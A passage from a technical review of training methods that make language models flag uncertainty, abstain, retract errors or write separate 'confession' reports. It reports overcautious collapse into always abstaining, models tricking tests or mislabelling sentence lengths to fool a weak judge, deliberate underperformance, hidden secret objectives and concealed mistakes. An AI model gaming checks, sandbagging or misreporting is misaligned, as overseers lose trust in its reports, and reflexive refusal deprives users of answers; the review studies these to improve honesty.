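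Calibration varied more when Guo and colleagues tested five datasets separately. Calibration error was 0.033 on Natural Questions but 0.211 on TriviaQA, where the model had become too cautious. It answered 68% of the questions there correctly, but its average confidence in its correct answers was only 0.55.

Both kinds of flag worked as triggers for retrieval. The model first answered from memory, and software retrieved evidence if the score was low or a marker indicated doubt. Across the five datasets, exact-match accuracy was 41.6% with the score and 40.9% with the marker, compared with 28.4% for an untrained model that always retrieved. The score also triggered searches for fewer questions (48%, compared with 61% for the marker). But the model always finished its first answer before the search, so this test could not measure any benefit from the marker appearing earlier.

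Guo and colleagues also compared the networks before and after training. In the confidence arm, the probabilities of the score's digits changed sharply, while those of the surrounding text changed little. The model's internal representations at those positions kept almost the same geometry in every layer. In the marker arm, the probabilities of words around the marker also changed, and the representations drifted further from the original in the later layers. The weights changed by similar amounts and in similar places in both arms, so extra training in one arm does not by itself explain the difference.

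Guo and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of learning. In their view, the pretrained model already has a rough internal signal of its confidence, and training on the score makes that signal clearer in the output. Training on the marker, they think, builds a new internal state for raising doubts in mid-reasoning. They also swapped the model's activations at single positions. Swaps at the confidence score had almost no effect, while swaps at random points in the reasoning had a larger one. The information behind the score therefore seems to build up over the whole response, although they call this evidence suggestive.

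### When caution pays too well

Any reward that ranks caution between a right and a wrong answer can teach a model to always be cautious. Early in training, the model fails at most hard questions, so caution often earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. If the model then chooses caution every time, it produces no more right answers for training to reinforce.

In *TruthRL* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Wei, Yang and colleagues studied such a reward for abstention. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. This matches the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose with a threshold of 0.5, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when *q*, the chance that the answer is right, is below one half.

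Under GRPO, if two of four rollouts abstain and two are wrong, each abstention has an advantage of +1. If two are right, one abstains, and one is wrong, the abstention's reward is below the group's average, so abstaining becomes less likely. With the simpler reward of 1 for right and −1 for everything else, abstentions and wrong answers always have the same advantage.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. They also varied the reward for abstaining.

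| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays below | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as wrong) | Never | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| 0, with a rule-based checker | 50% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

With a neutral reward, the model more than halved its errors and still answered more questions correctly than before training. Raising the reward to 0.5 prevented a few more errors but lowered correct answers by six points. In the last row, the model almost stopped answering. The only change was replacing the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based checker, which probably rejected right answers in unexpected wording. Attempts then rarely earned a reward, so abstaining was the best response to the faulty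 labels.

Training on the model's current answers also helped. Across four datasets, DPO on fixed pairs left 51.1% of answers wrong, compared with 18.8% for GRPO. Renewing the pairs after each round lowered the DPO figure to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

Collapse can happen even when the checker makes no mistakes. Arora and colleagues built a maze in which a small neural network can either find the goal or walk to a safe square that is much easier to reach. The goal earns 1, the safe square earns *c*, and hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. If *c* is 0.5, this is the TruthRL reward on a different scale. With *c* = 0.4, GRPO produced a policy that always walked to the safe square within a few updates of training. RLOO, a related method that compares each rollout with the average of the others, did the same for every tested value from 0.3 upwards.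 With *c* = 0.1, RLOO instead produced a policy that stopped using the safe square.

### Why the collapse is hard to reverse

Let *p*(S), *p*(F) and *p*(E) be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

*J* = *p*(S) + *c* × *p*(F)

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each outcome and converts the scores into probabilities, as a language model does for tokens. The slope of *J* with respect to the success score is then *p*(S) × (1 − *J*). With *c* = 0.4, if the policy falls back 98% of the time and succeeds 1% of the time, the slope is about 0.006. If the success rate drops to 0.01% and errors become equally rare, the slope is about 0.00006. The expected reward would still rise if the policy tried more often, but the update in that direction is now almost zero. Arora and colleagues prove that updates shrink in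 this way whenever a policy chooses one outcome almost every time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation slows the shrinking but does not stop it.

Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a logarithmic objective instead:

*J*(log) = (1 − *c*) × log *p*(S) + *c* × log(1 − *p*(E))

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rarer, and the second as errors become certain. In the example, the slope for the success score stays near 0.6 whether the policy succeeds 1% or 0.01% of the time. The probability of success cancels out because the slope of a logarithm is 1 divided by its argument.

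The proof assumes exact probabilities, but training estimates them from rollouts. If no rollout in the group succeeds, the first term has nothing to reinforce. With *c* = 0.8, maze runs with 16 or 32 rollouts per update still collapsed, while runs with 64 kept a nonzero success rate.

The logarithm also weakens the model's incentive to stop attempting a question altogether. If an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q* below *c*, the expected reward is highest when the model never attempts the question, but the logarithmic objective is highest when it does so with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*). With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, the model would attempt the question 22% of the time.

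Arora and colleagues used GracefulRL to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics with five values of *c*. Each value had its own instruction in the prompt, from always attempting an answer at *c* = 0 to avoiding guesses at *c* = 0.8. After training, the model's error rate on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was 79.1% with the *c* = 0 instruction and 8.9% with the *c* = 0.8 instruction. Its success rate was only 3.1 points lower at *c* = 0.8. Since the model solved at most 21% of the problems at *c* = 0, it must have abstained on at least 73% at *c* = 0.8.

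Ordinary updates were unreliable on these problems too. RLOO with *c* = 0.4 led a smaller Qwen3 model to abstain on every training question. When Arora and colleagues instead tied the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate, both models eventually almost stopped abstaining.

Training a model to be cautious can also make it succeed more often. In a version of Minesweeper where the model could fall back on avoiding the mines without finishing the board, GracefulRL with *c* = 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and lowered the error rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suspect that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

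TruthRL and GracefulRL train a model to abstain or fall back on a whole task, not to mark single claims. The danger is milder for markers because the model still gives an answer. Under the reward used by Guo and colleagues, a marked answer earns 3.5*q* on average, so a model that marked everything would still gain by answering better, though readers would learn nothing from its markers.

That reward does little to prevent this outcome on hard questions. The trained model is 28.5% accurate on the six datasets, so marking every answer once would earn an average of 3.5 × 0.285, or 1.00 points. The model's mixture of marked and unmarked answers earns 1.02, while perfectly placed markers would earn 1.43. Selective marking therefore added almost no reward on these datasets, even though the model marked wrong answers far more often than right ones.

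### Probes that grade corrections and retractions

A marker leaves the doubtful claim for someone else to check. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own false claims. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses probes on the model's activations to find doubtful claims and to provide the reward.

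Gemma wrote long factual answers to provide training data for the probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the answers into single claims and checked each by web search. Of about 5 million claims, 23% lacked support. One probe learned to locate claims in the text, and another to predict which were false. Gemma then responded to the false claims, and Gemini graded the responses so that two more probes could learn to recognise good corrections and good retractions.

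During reinforcement learning, the probes flag a doubtful claim, and the model responds to a separate prompt by keeping, correcting or retracting it. The reward is a probe's score for the response multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance. The update uses CISPO, a relative of GRPO. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had checked every response by web search.

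Gemma found it much easier to retract false claims than to correct them. Before training, 69% of its retractions properly withdrew the false claim, but only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. Training therefore steers the model towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions, so that it does not retract everything.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the new text. If they read the trained model's own activations during training, the model could learn to change those activations without improving what it writes. With a frozen copy, only the text affects the score. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, but Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this in their training run.

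On 999 held-out questions, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. For each doubtful claim, it drew 32 responses and used the probes to choose the best. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | Needs probes during use |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 | No |
| Corrections and retractions in the text improve the rest of the answer | 35 | Yes |
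| Corrections and retractions resolve the claims they address | 13 | Yes |

Without the probes, users would get only the first 10 points. The other 48 depend on probes that interrupt the answer at the right place. Training accounts for only part of those 48. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the same work, reports that the untrained model with probes and inserted corrections already achieved a 24.9% reduction through the effect on later text. The untrained model's total reduction was close to the 31% that the trained model achieved when the corrections stayed outside the answer.

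Mid-answer corrections have the advantage of strongly affecting later text, which a score at the end of an answer cannot do. After an early retraction, the model avoids some claims that would have built on the error, and it may also become more careful in general. With the corrections inserted, it made 59 claims per answer instead of 64, too small a drop to explain most of the improvement. In rare cases, repeated interruptions caused the text to degenerate.

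The probes caught 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Overall, it corrected or retracted about a third of its hallucinations. Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and also graded these results, so errors it consistently misses would not show up in them, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

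In the RLFR experiments, Gemma also gave its own corrections and retractions written grades from 1 to 10. When the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each false claim, selecting responses with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than selecting them by these grades. The activations therefore contain information about errors that the model does not express when asked. RLFR uses that information but does not train the model to report it unprompted, because the probes are used to choose the claim and the prompt then presents the text as a student's work in which a grader has already found a possible error.

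## Separate reports made after the answer

Markers and corrections are part of the answer, so any reward for the answer also affects them. A developer can avoid this by asking the model, after it has answered, for a separate report on where the answer fell short. OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to write such reports, which it calls confessions. They cover every kind of failing, including false statements, broken instructions and cheating on tests.

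### From answer to report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model first answers the user as usual. The developer then requests a report on that answer through a system message. The report lists the explicit and implicit objectives the answer should have met, analyses whether it met each one, and names any uncertainties or judgement calls.

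In the Curie example, the report might list "give the year of the chemistry prize" as an objective, state that the answer did not meet it, and explain that 1921 was a guess.

A separate model, the judge, scores the report on whether it lists every objective, gives an accurate analysis and covers the uncertainties. The judge doesn't need a label showing whether the answer was right. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 25% of training is devoted to these reports and the rest to ordinary tasks.

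### Why the rewards stay apart

The score for the report never changes the reward for the answer. Suppose the model has wrongly answered "1921", and the judge of the answer misses the error 60% of the time. The judge of the report accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. Each acceptance earns 1 point.

If an admission cancelled the answer's reward, admitting the error would earn 0.9 points on average and denying it would earn 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so training would favour denial. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its 0.6 either way, and training favours admission because it earns 0.9 for the report, compared with 0.5 for denial. Admissions must not raise the answer's reward either, or the model could earn more by making errors and then confessing them.

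Developers could later undo the separation by using confessions to find bad answers and penalising the model for them. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training favours dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones.

Separate rewards for answers and reports still train the same weights, so learning to report could in principle change how the model answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to report honestly. The adapter is a small set of added weights that is inactive while the main model answers.

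### Results on GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from its training tasks. On average, the model misbehaved without reporting it in 4.4% of all answers. This figure alone is weak evidence of how reliable the reports are, because a model that misbehaved in 10% of its answers and reported half of those cases would score 5%. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, adds that the model confessed at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 tests.

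Five of these tests measured hallucination. The summary gives the following shares of all answers:

| | Admitted a hallucination | Did not admit one |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations. It also falsely admitted a hallucination in 21% of the answers that contained none, and 78% of its admissions were correct. The four shares add up to 95.3%. If the missing 4.7% were all hallucinations the model did not admit, the share it admitted would fall to 84%.

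If the reporting rates stayed the same but only 5% of answers contained hallucinations, about 19% of the model's admissions would be correct. This matters for VentureBeat's suggestion to send an answer to a person for review whenever the report admits a violation or high uncertainty.

The rate of false admissions also varies between models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to hallucinating citations in 8 of 40 questions, compared with 1 of 40 for each of two Qwen models. The paper counts these confessions as false because nobody had trained Llama to invent citations. But models sometimes invent citations without such training, so some of the confessions may have been accurate.

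In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI examined the effect of training. They gave a judge model a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and had it sort reports from before and after a newer training run into five classes, ranging from blaming the behaviour for a failed objective to denying that it took place. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was much more likely to name the failure outright instead of saying it was unsure.

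Reports got worse on one test, which checked whether the model deliberately answered badly to avoid the consequences of a high score. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out its motive.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, and in January 2026 Barak and colleagues still described larger-scale training as a future step. They hope to include confessions in all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning, because the judge needs no labels. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models still hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”*.

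### Whether honesty is the easier report

A model could learn to fool the judge of its report as well as the judge of its answer. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the report's reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking the tests earns more reward on average. A false report might also fool its judge 50% of the time. But a model that has cheated can show how it did so, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, the honest report earns more on average.

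The argument also depends on an admission of a fault being easier to check than a claim that everything is fine, because the judge can check the one fault admitted instead of searching the whole answer.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the reports. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of a different length. As training went on, the judge missed more violations in the answers, but the reports became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

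Word counts are a favourable case because anyone can check a miscounted sentence once it has been pointed out. When a fault is subtle, the model may get a higher reward for omitting it than for reporting it. Suppose the judge notices the omission 2% of the time, but misunderstands an honest explanation of the fault and marks the report down 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model scores higher by admitting a few trivial faults and leaving out the serious one.

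Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured a similar trade-off. They didn't train confessions, but one of their tasks has the same structure. A model judges whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" earns a reward *b* without any check, even if the program has a bug. The verdict "buggy" earns *r*, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, an honest "buggy" earns *p* × *r* on average, so it should win when

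*p* × *r* > *b*

Across seven settings, including logic problems and abstention in school mathematics, honesty had not collapsed at the end of any run above this threshold. It collapsed in most runs below the threshold, although some runs just under it recovered because the model got better at proving its honest verdicts during training. One code model found a working input 73.5% of the time, so the reward for honesty had to be about 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict. But when the reward for honesty was too large, with *p* × *r* at three times *b*, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

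In confession training, a model's claim that its answer was fine resembles the unchecked verdict "correct". The results suggest that the model will report honestly only if the judge usually recognises a true admission, and that a large bonus for admissions could lead the model to make false ones.

It is harder for a model to convince a judge that it made a factual error than that it cheated. If the judge also lacks the correct date of Curie's prize, it may accept "the year is correct" and reject a true admission as unfounded. The model can still offer evidence that it was guessing, but it can't show that the date is wrong without the correct date or a source.

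### Admissions learned from examples

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to report errors after it answers. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about 385 school-level questions. Each question appears once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The loss includes the false answers, so the model also learns to make mistakes. Li and colleagues intended this because they wanted the model to admit its own errors.

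The model's tendency to admit errors after fine-tuning carried over to questions about secret objectives. Li and colleagues gave the model a secret objective, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the cost, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having one. The fine-tuned model reported almost perfectly whether it had one, with an F1 of 0.98, and remained just as capable of carrying out the objective.

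GPT-4.1 wrote the false answers on request and the questions were easy, so it probably knew the correct answer in nearly every case. Training on these examples therefore teaches a model to admit factual errors it can already recognise, but gives it little practice in finding others.

### Errors the model believes

A model can report that it ignored a word limit or made up a source because it has the information to recognise the fault. But if it has wrongly learned that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921, an honest report will confirm that date. VentureBeat describes this as a limit of confessions. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed cases to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

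The high rate of admitted hallucinations is consistent with this. ML Safety Newsletter describes the tests as provoking hallucinations about obscure knowledge, where a model is often guessing and may be able to detect that it is. The rate could be much lower for errors made with confidence.

*HACK* (2025) finds that a model sometimes states something false with high certainty even when it has the right fact. Asking for a report gives the model a chance to recheck its answer, which could help with these errors. In Tsui's experiments with inserted errors, forcing the model to continue with a correction word reduced its blind spot for its own errors by 89.3% on average, without any training.

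Asking a model to check its answer often isn't enough, however. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and then judge its own answers. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught only about a third of its errors. It was better at rejecting plausible wrong answers that it hadn't written. We would expect this if the model believed many of its own errors.

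Gemma's activations contained some information that its replies did not. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, a probe on its activations just after the original answer predicted whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61. Gemma's stated confidence and other outward signals predicted this no better than chance.

Newer models can be much better at rating their answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 99 TriviaQA questions. After each answer, the model reported the probability that it was right, in response to a separate request. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.96 for Sonnet and 0.92 for DeepSeek, but the models made only eight and nine errors, so the figures are imprecise. Rewording the request also moved 4% to 9% of the ratings across a threshold of 0.8.

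Two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine also appeared in all three further answers that Meyer and colleagues sampled.

Training a model to assess itself may not help it catch such consistent errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They read the predictions from a probe trained together with each model, not from written text. On topics outside the training data, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' written estimates.

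However, the predictions mostly tracked how consistently the model chose the same option when the questions were unlike those in training. For one model tested on new medical topics, predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When this model reliably chose the same wrong option, it often predicted that it would be right. Predictions tracked accuracy more closely only on questions similar to the training data.

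Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) showed that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own proposed answers were true. It also described models trained to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. That skill partly carried over to new tasks, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage when reporting on its own answer, because it can draw on the internal activations that produced it. They have not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, though it concerns predictions of general behaviour rather than errors in a particular answer. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour fitted other models almost as well, and larger models were no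 better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

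## Why one objective outperforms another

Most results on flagging come from comparing a trained model with an untrained one or an earlier system, so they provide little evidence about which objective is best. A fair test would train the same model on the same labels with each objective, then score every version on the same text. Zhang and colleagues come closest with LOVEC, in which the model writes a confidence score after every sentence.

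### One model trained three ways

Llama 3 8B first wrote a short description of each subject in WildHallucinations. A fact-checker graded every sentence from 0 to 10, and these grades became the target scores. Zhang and colleagues trained the model for one epoch with SFT to teach it the format, then for one more epoch with SFT, DPO or GRPO. In the DPO pairs, the rejected output contained the same sentences with random wrong scores. GRPO used a logarithmic reward for the scores and a small bonus for true sentences.

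All three versions then scored the same finished answers. Brier scores and calibration errors are in %, and lower is better for both.

| Second epoch | WildHallucinations: Brier | Calibration error | Spearman correlation | Biographies: Brier | PopQA: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.1 | 15.2 | 0.51 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| GRPO | 5.7 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 8.5 | 11.3 |

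DPO and GRPO lowered the Brier score by a third to a half compared with SFT, and neither was consistently better. With Gemma 2 9B in place of Llama, DPO had the lower Brier score on all three datasets (4.1 against 7.3 on WildHallucinations).

Whether DPO or GRPO does better also depends on the test. Normally the model can see the scores it gave to earlier sentences. When Zhang and colleagues hid those scores, GRPO's Brier score on WildHallucinations rose to 8.1, while DPO's rose only to 7.2. On TriviaQA's short answers, AUROC was 0.71 for DPO, 0.69 for GRPO and 0.56 for SFT. SFT had the lowest calibration error there, at 2.0%, but its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

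The comparison has two weaknesses. First, SFT may have had less training. Zhang and colleagues also list results at several points during GRPO training, and the figures at step 0 are identical to the SFT row above. Either the second epoch of SFT left every figure unchanged to one decimal place, or the SFT row describes the shared starting model, which had one epoch of training instead of two.

The labels also came from different sources. GPT-4o graded the sentences for SFT and DPO, while a frozen copy of Llama graded them for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO with Llama's grades, which allows a fairer comparison on WildHallucinations.

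| Training | Grades from | Brier | Calibration error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | GPT-4o | 9.1 | 15.2 | 0.51 |
| SFT | Llama | 8.2 | 9.0 | 0.50 |
| DPO | GPT-4o | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| DPO | Llama | 7.2 | 9.8 | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Llama | 5.7 | 2.5 | 0.57 |

When Llama supplies all the grades, GRPO's lead over DPO in Brier score grows from 0.3 to 1.5 points. DPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.0, and its calibration error is slightly higher than SFT's. Much of DPO's apparent advantage over SFT therefore depended on good labels.

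### Graded penalties

Zhang and colleagues attribute SFT's weakness partly to its loss, which doesn't depend on how far a wrong score is from the target. To see what each model had learned about the scale, they listed the most probable next tokens after a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, and a false one about MiniGPT-4, an AI model. The table gives the first five.

| Training | After the true sentence | After the false sentence |
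|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10, 0, 1, 4, 8 | 0, 10, 1, 4, 2 |
| DPO | 10, 9, 8, 7, 11 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| GRPO | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 |

The GRPO model ranked neighbouring scores next to each other. The DPO model mostly did too, apart from an 11, which isn't on the scale. After the false sentence, the SFT model's second-ranked score was 10, at the opposite end of the scale from its first. However, its first-ranked score for that sentence was arguably the best of the three, and two sentences are only an illustration.

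SFT's disorder may not reflect a lack of knowledge. Suppose that sentences of a certain kind are entirely true 60% of the time and entirely false otherwise. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives "10" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.4, so its top two choices are correctly the two ends of the scale. The problem arises when the model has to give a single score. Zhang and colleagues always used the most probable token, here 10, which gives an average squared error of 0.40. Under a logarithmic or squared-error reward, the best score is 6, with an average squared error of 0.24.

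This could explain why the SFT model was severely overconfident. If so, software could partly correct the overconfidence without more training by averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, that gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Zhang and colleagues tried a different fix, a regression loss that penalises a score by its distance from the target. It made SFT worse, raising the Brier score from 9.1 to 12.9 and lowering the Spearman correlation from 0.51 to 0.47. They conclude that SFT is inherently limited for this task. One failed variant is weak evidence for that, especially as they give few details of the loss. If the loss acted on the average of the possible scores, that average could match a target of 6 while the model still wrote 10.

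Whether GRPO produced better calibration than SFT depended on the shape of the penalty. On WildHallucinations, GRPO's Brier score was 5.7 with a logarithmic reward, 7.0 with a squared-error reward and 8.5 with a linear one. All three rewards take distance into account, but the linear version was slightly worse than SFT on the same grades (8.2).

DPO is harder to explain this way, because its loss has no graded penalty either. If the target is 2, a rejected score of 3 counts as much as a rejected 10. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that the fact-checker gives a sentence the grade *a*. The rejected score is equally likely to be any of the other ten values, so among pairs that contain both *a* and *b*, the share that prefers *a* is *P*(*a*)/(*P*(*a*) + *P*(*b*)). For a single score, the DPO loss is then lowest when

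*π*(*a*) is proportional to *π*(ref)(*a*) × *P*(*a*)^(1/*β*)

The reference model has already had an epoch of SFT, so its probabilities should be close to *P*. DPO then sharpens the distribution without moving its peak, so a fully trained DPO model should write the same scores as a fully trained SFT model. DPO's advantage must have another source, perhaps how quickly each loss changes the scores.

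### Credit to the right tokens

In SFT, most of the loss comes from the sentences rather than their scores. If a sentence has 20 tokens and its score has one, the model trains mostly on text that it generated itself and already assigns high probability. In a DPO pair, the shared sentences largely cancel, so the update comes mainly from the scores. SFT with a loss on only the score tokens would test this explanation, but LOVEC's comparisons don't include it.

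Liu and Wang, at the University of Michigan, make a related argument against GRPO. In their method, CURE, the model reasons about a question, lists the claims it could make and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The final answer uses only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8.

Training starts with SFT on about 3,000 examples. A round of GRPO then rewards relevant, checkable claims that match the reasoning. Next, DPO trains the confidence scores. For each of 4,000 prompts, the model writes four outputs, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected output. Llama 3.3 70B produces the preferred output by correcting the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them, without changing the claims. A last round of GRPO rewards true claims and masks the confidence tokens, so the reward doesn't directly change them.

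Liu and Wang chose DPO for the confidence stage because GRPO compares whole answers that make different claims. The reward for each claim might be, for example, 1 minus the squared error of its confidence.

| Answer | Claims and confidence | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five true claims at 0.9 | 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 |
| B | Three true claims at 0.9, two false at 0.3 | 3 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.91 = 4.79 |
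| C | The same claims as B, all at 0.9 | 3 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.19 = 3.35 |

Answer B flags both of its errors, while A gives every claim the same score. GRPO would still favour A over B, because A happened to contain no errors. A DPO pair of B and C differs only in the confidence given to the two false claims.

This is a problem of noise, since an honest score still gets the highest average reward for each claim. The differences in content should average out with enough rollouts. The results on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, fit this explanation only weakly.

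| Training after the first two stages | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 15.7% | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| GRPO for facts and confidence, 4 rollouts | 82.2% | 18.1% | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| GRPO for facts and confidence, 16 rollouts | 83.9% | 15.4% | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| GRPO for confidence only, 16 rollouts | 78.5% | 13.6% | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO for confidence | 82.5% | 15.9% | 0.214 | 0.648 |
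| DPO for confidence, then GRPO for facts | 84.4% | 13.6% | 0.195 | 0.667 |

When GRPO trained facts and confidence together, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Liu and Wang trace this partly to the model's progress, because high confidence everywhere is penalized less as false claims become rare. Giving false claims more weight raised AUROC only from 0.620 to 0.621, and using four times as many rollouts raised it by only 0.012.

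Another flaw in the joint reward was that it could favor adding false claims. It gave each claim up to 1 point for truth and up to 1 for calibration, then deducted a fixed penalty. With the penalty of 0.6 used in the main experiments, an extra false claim with a confidence of 0 would earn the full point for calibration, a net gain of 0.4. Joint training might do better with a reward that gives no net gain for such claims.

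The results support DPO less clearly than Liu and Wang suggest. DPO improved AUROC, but it left the calibration error almost unchanged and made the Brier score worse. GRPO for confidence alone did better on both of those measures. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC because a model can get a low calibration error by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. That is reasonable for flags, since a developer can adjust the threshold afterwards, but no threshold can separate errors from correct answers that have the same score.

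DPO also had more information to learn from. Its preferred outputs came from a much larger model that used the fact-checker's verdicts to rewrite the scores and the reasoning, while GRPO received only a number for each rollout. The comparison therefore varies the supervision as well as the objective.

DPO's four-point gain in accuracy is surprising because its pairs contain the same claims. The gain probably comes from the confidence threshold, which removes more of the false claims once the scores improve.

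On biographies, DPO raised AUROC from 0.618 to 0.688 and cut the calibration error from 43.8% to 19.5%. The last stage then lowered AUROC to 0.676. The original Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.691 when Liu and Wang read its confidence from its token probabilities. On this dataset, the full procedure taught the model to express doubt in its text, but that doubt separated true claims from false ones no better than the original token probabilities did.

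LOVEC shows that GRPO can work even when rollouts differ in content. Its rollouts also contained different sentences, yet GRPO cut the calibration error from 15.2% to 2.5%. LOVEC's reward was mainly about confidence, and training ran for 5,667 steps. The Spearman correlation rose by less than 0.02 in the first 1,500 steps and by 0.06 over the whole run. Liu and Wang trained for one epoch on 4,000 prompts, so their GRPO run for confidence may have stopped too early.

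In LOVEC's free-form results, where each Llama model scored its own new answers to WildHallucinations questions, GRPO had the higher correlation and DPO the lower calibration error. These results contradict the idea that DPO is better at ranking claims and GRPO at setting the overall level of confidence.

The benefit of masking the confidence tokens is also uncertain. Accuracy and AUROC both rose on FactBench during the last stage, but no run in the table removes only the mask.

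Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, prefer DPO to GRPO for a similar reason, though they aim to reduce errors in models that answer questions about images rather than to flag them. Their training compares the probability of the same answer with the image visible and with it masked, to discourage guesses based on the text alone. A pairwise loss can include this comparison directly, while GRPO would need extra rollouts without the image.

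### Negative examples

SFT trains only on good outputs, while DPO and GRPO also train on bad ones. LOVEC and CURE can't isolate the value of the bad outputs because they also change other parts of the training. A study of code completion comes closer to isolating it.

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fill a gap in a program. Such models sometimes call functions or import packages that don't exist. For each gap, the preferred output was the developer's original code. A stronger model wrote the rejected output, a plausible version with an invented name or argument. SFT used only the preferred outputs from about 100,000 pairs, while DPO and ORPO used both outputs in each pair.

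The table gives the share of completions that exactly matched the original code, on a test of 1,950 gaps in seven programming languages. For the last column, the program cut each completion to the correct number of lines before scoring it.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model | 7B model, cut to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
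| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

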